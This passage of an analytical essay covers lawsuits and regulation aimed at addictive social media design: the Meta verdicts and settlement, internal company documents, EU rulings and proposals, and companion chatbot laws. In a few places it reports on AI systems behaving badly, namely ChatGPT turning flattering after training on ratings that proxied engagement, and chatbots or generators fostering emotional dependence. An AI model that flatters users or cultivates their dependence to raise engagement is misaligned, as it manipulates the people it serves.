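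In about nine minutes, Meta earns enough from advertising to pay its share of the award. But thousands of similar claims are pending, and 2,000 awards of that size would cost it $8.4 billion.

A second Los Angeles trial would have tested the claims of two teenagers who said they began using YouTube as early as age three. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) reports that Meta settled with the second teenager after jury selection had begun. Snap settled on 2 November. So there is still only one jury verdict on this kind of personal claim.

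The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about safety and enabling child exploitation. In August, a judge added $567 million under the law of public nuisance, which covers harm to a whole community. He found that Meta's platforms had contributed significantly to a youth mental health crisis in the state. Meta is challenging both orders. A separate New Mexico penalty of $25 billion, announced in October, concerns privacy and hate speech.

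The largest case ended on 26 August 2026, when Meta settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general a few days into a federal trial. It denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years and to change Instagram and Facebook for teenagers in the following ways:

- Teenagers get two hours a day across both apps and all their accounts, and only a parent can lift the limit.
- The apps are blocked from midnight to 6 a.m., and most notifications are silent during school hours.
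- A prompt appears after every 15 minutes of continuous scrolling.
- Teenagers can turn off autoplay and choose a feed that isn't personalised.

National Law Review's *Meta's $18 Billion Settlement* reports that the judge approved the agreement. The time limit should have much more effect than TikTok's did, because a teenager can't dismiss it alone. The rest of the settlement is weaker. The personalised feed remains the default and Meta doesn't have to change how it ranks posts, as Mondaq's *Meta's $18 Billion Settlement* points out. The money also puts little pressure on Meta's business model, since the full sum, spread over ten years, is less than 1 per cent of its recent advertising revenue.

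Teenagers who reach the limit can also open TikTok instead. The settlement tries to prevent this by making about 30 per cent of the money conditional on Snap, TikTok and YouTube accepting similar terms. This gives the states a strong reason to pursue Meta's rivals. If they succeed, Meta pays more, but its teenage users would have fewer apps without similar limits to switch to.

### What the companies' documents reveal

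Lawsuits have made internal company documents public. The most specific concern TikTok and were revealed in 2024, when Kentucky's lawyers failed to redact a court filing properly. TikTok had found that people form a habit after watching 260 videos. Some videos last only eight seconds, so a new user could watch 260 in under 35 minutes.

The figure of 260 videos is less precise than it sounds. Many companies look for the amount of early use that best predicts who will stay, and people who watch 260 videos may stay because they already liked the app. The state's investigators made the claim that these people were then likely to become addicted. Still, the figure shows that TikTok measured habit and treated it as a target. Other documents from the case suggest that TikTok judged its time-limit tool partly by whether it improved press coverage, and that one project manager wrote that the goal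 was not to reduce the time people spent.

Filings against Meta quote an employee who called Instagram a drug and another who replied that they were "basically pushers". These remarks are good evidence that some staff were worried, although the employees may have been joking. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified that Meta designed its software to encourage use even when this damaged users' mental health.

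The states' lawyers also emphasised Project Mercury, a 2020 study in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta dropped the project and says its method was flawed, because participants' expectations could have produced the result. The company deserves criticism for not publishing the results. But the much larger Facebook deactivation trial that year found an improvement of only 0.06 standard deviations, so withholding the study probably did not conceal a large average harm.

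Settlements limit how much more the public will learn. Meta settled with the states the day after Mosseri testified and before Mark Zuckerberg took the stand. Settling also keeps insider documents out of public view, according to The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026).

### Objections to the lawsuits

The companies argue that ranking is speech, like a newspaper's choice of front page. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court agreed that a platform expresses itself when it applies its own standards to decide what appears in a feed. But the majority did not decide whether the same protection covers an algorithm that responds only to what users do. Feeds that optimise purely for engagement fit that description better than most, so the companies' claim may be weaker for those feeds. In September 2025, a federal appeals court declined to block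 most of a California law that restricts personalised feeds for minors, though it blocked a rule about hiding like counts.

Mike Masnick, who edits the technology blog Techdirt, argues that courts can't separate design from content. If every video on Instagram showed paint drying, he says, endless scroll and autoplay would hook nobody, so a lawsuit over design is really about what people posted.

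He is right that the design needs appealing content to work, but the design can still increase use. In the Netflix study, people had the same programmes available and watched less when the next episode didn't start by itself. A court could ask how much extra use a feature causes when the content stays the same, which companies already measure whenever they test a new feature. His argument is much stronger against claims about recommendation, because that feature consists of choosing content.

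It is also hard to prove that an app harmed one person. Let R₁ be the risk of depression among heavy users and R₀ the risk they would have had without the app. The share of depressed heavy users whose depression the app caused is then

(R₁ − R₀) / R₁

If heavy users have a 13 per cent risk of depression and would have a 10 per cent risk without the app, the app accounts for 3 in 13 of their cases, or 23 per cent. So a depressed heavy user picked at random would probably have been depressed anyway. The app would account for more than half of the cases only if it more than doubled the risk, and nothing in the deactivation trials suggests an average effect of that size.

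Jurors hear about one person's history, which can change how likely it seems that the company harmed that person. They might learn that a girl's symptoms eased whenever she lost her phone. A California jury also has to find only that the company's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, even if other things contributed. Still, the states' cases seem better suited to the evidence, because a small effect on millions of teenagers can matter a lot even if nobody can say which of them it harmed.

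Most of what plaintiffs have won in the lawsuits applies to minors. The two-hour limit ends when a user turns 18, although the best evidence of overconsumption comes from adults. Change will probably be easiest for minors, because courts and legislators have more freedom to restrict what children use and objections about paternalism carry less weight, but limiting changes to minors leaves most users with the same feed.

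### European regulation

The European Commission has been more willing to question the design of the feed itself, including for adults. On 6 February 2026, it reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design, including infinite scroll, breaches the EU's Digital Services Act by pushing people into what it called "autopilot mode". Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to challenge them. Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media* notes that the Commission made similar findings about Facebook and Instagram in July.

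In preliminary findings in November, the Commission criticised the objective of TikTok's For You feed. It objects that the feed gives people more of whatever they watch, even videos about sadness or body image, and gives viewing time more weight than pressing "not interested". According to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*, the Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they prefer and to stop using viewing time as a signal.

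Removing viewing time from TikTok's ranking would change more than most proposals would, because it is the one signal that every viewer gives for every video. Without it, TikTok would know far less about people who never press anything. Its feed might get worse for them, or it might rely more on comments, a signal that rewards arguments on X. TikTok could test this in a month by removing viewing time for a random group and surveying everyone. None of the EU findings is final, but if the Commission confirms them, it can fine each company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

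The Commission has also proposed a new consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026. A service that foreseeably encourages "compulsive or excessive" use would have to let people switch off certain features. National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act* lists autoplay, continuous content without pauses, notifications unrelated to the user's own activity, rewards for engaging at set intervals and features that simulate personal relationships. According to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), the draft also treats continuing to use a service as a consumer decision. That should make it easier to apply consumer law to free apps that take up people's time.

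ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, objects that "addictive design" is a made-up category because no clinical evidence shows that these features cause addiction. It says books and television might also be addictive by the Commission's definition. This is a fair criticism of the name, but it matters less to the rule, which depends on compulsive or excessive use rather than a diagnosis. However, the draft doesn't define "compulsive" or "excessive". National Law Review suggests that a company's own records may settle many cases, since a company that refined a feature to increase time spent can hardly claim that it could not have foreseen the effect.

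Other critics think the proposal is too weak because the features stay on until someone turns them off. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* quotes the Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak, who called this a "historic mistake". The Social Democratic group in the European Parliament wants the features off by default. The evidence on Take a Break and other user controls supports this position. A default-off rule would restrict adults very little, because anyone who likes autoplay could still turn it on.

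The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on the proposal, and its rules would apply only 12 months after they entered into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

### Rules for companion chatbots

California's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. Companies must make clear that the chatbot is artificial where a reasonable person might be misled, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also suggest a break at least every three hours to users they know are minors. An early draft also required companies to stop chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, but legislators removed that requirement. New York requires a reminder every three hours that the user isn't talking to a human.

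These reminders are unlikely to have much effect. Many people who talk to a companion for hours already know that it is software, and most sessions end long before a reminder to take a break every three hours would appear.

The EU's proposed KIDS Act, published on 17 September 2026, is more ambitious. Companion apps and general chatbots that minors can use would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". According to National Law Review's *EU KIDS Act*, providers would also have to test and monitor their chatbots, with fines of up to 6 per cent of turnover.

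Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, asks how a company could test for a harm that may emerge only over time. The British trials of friendlier chatbots did measure such changes, but they required four weeks and more than 2,000 adults. Few companies will repeat that for every update, and deliberately testing for dependence in children would be hard to justify. A regulator could instead require companies to track existing users and report how many talk to the chatbot for hours a day or keep trying to stop.

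### Content made for one person

Most of these rules are written for platforms where people post things for others to see. The Digital Services Act, for instance, defines an online platform as a service that spreads its users' content to the public. A service that privately generates songs for one listener may not meet that definition. The table shows how far each rule would probably reach.

| Rule | Status | Private stream of generated songs | Companion chatbot |
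|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's settlement with US states | Agreed in August 2026 | Outside it | Outside it as a separate app |
| EU findings against TikTok | Preliminary | Probably outside the law behind them | Probably outside the law behind them |
| California's companion law | In force | Outside it | Disclosure, and breaks for minors |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposed | Not among the listed services | Limits on simulated relationships with minors |
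| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed | Off switch for continuous play | Off switch for simulated relationships |
| US negligence law | One verdict, under appeal | Possible, if a listener proves injury | Possible, if a user proves injury |

The Digital Fairness Act would have the widest reach, since it applies to any business that deals with consumers. But an off switch would only add a pause between songs. If the songs themselves were the problem, because a generator had learned exactly how to keep one woman listening, she could only switch off the whole service.

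In a negligence case, an American court could in principle consider how a company trained the generator. Section 230 would probably be less of an obstacle than it is for feeds, because it protects companies from liability for other people's content, and here the company's own system makes the songs. Free speech protection could be a bigger obstacle, since a song is more obviously expression than the order of a feed. Courts have barely addressed the question. In a case brought by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself, a federal judge in Florida refused in May 2025 to rule at an early stage that a Character.AI chatbot's replies were protected speech. The parties settled in January 2026, before an appeals court could consider the issue.

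A rule for generative systems would have to cover the reward used to train them. A legislature could forbid companies to train on session length or return visits, much as the Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time. But ratings can serve as a proxy for engagement, as they did when ChatGPT became too flattering. An outsider also can't tell from a generated song what reward was used to train the model.

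Requiring a long-term holdout may be more practical. The company would give a random group of users a version it had not tuned for engagement. It would then report to a regulator how long those users and everyone else listened, and whether the people in each group were glad a month later that they had listened. Nobody would have to decide which songs are too compelling, and the comparison would work even if every listener heard something different.
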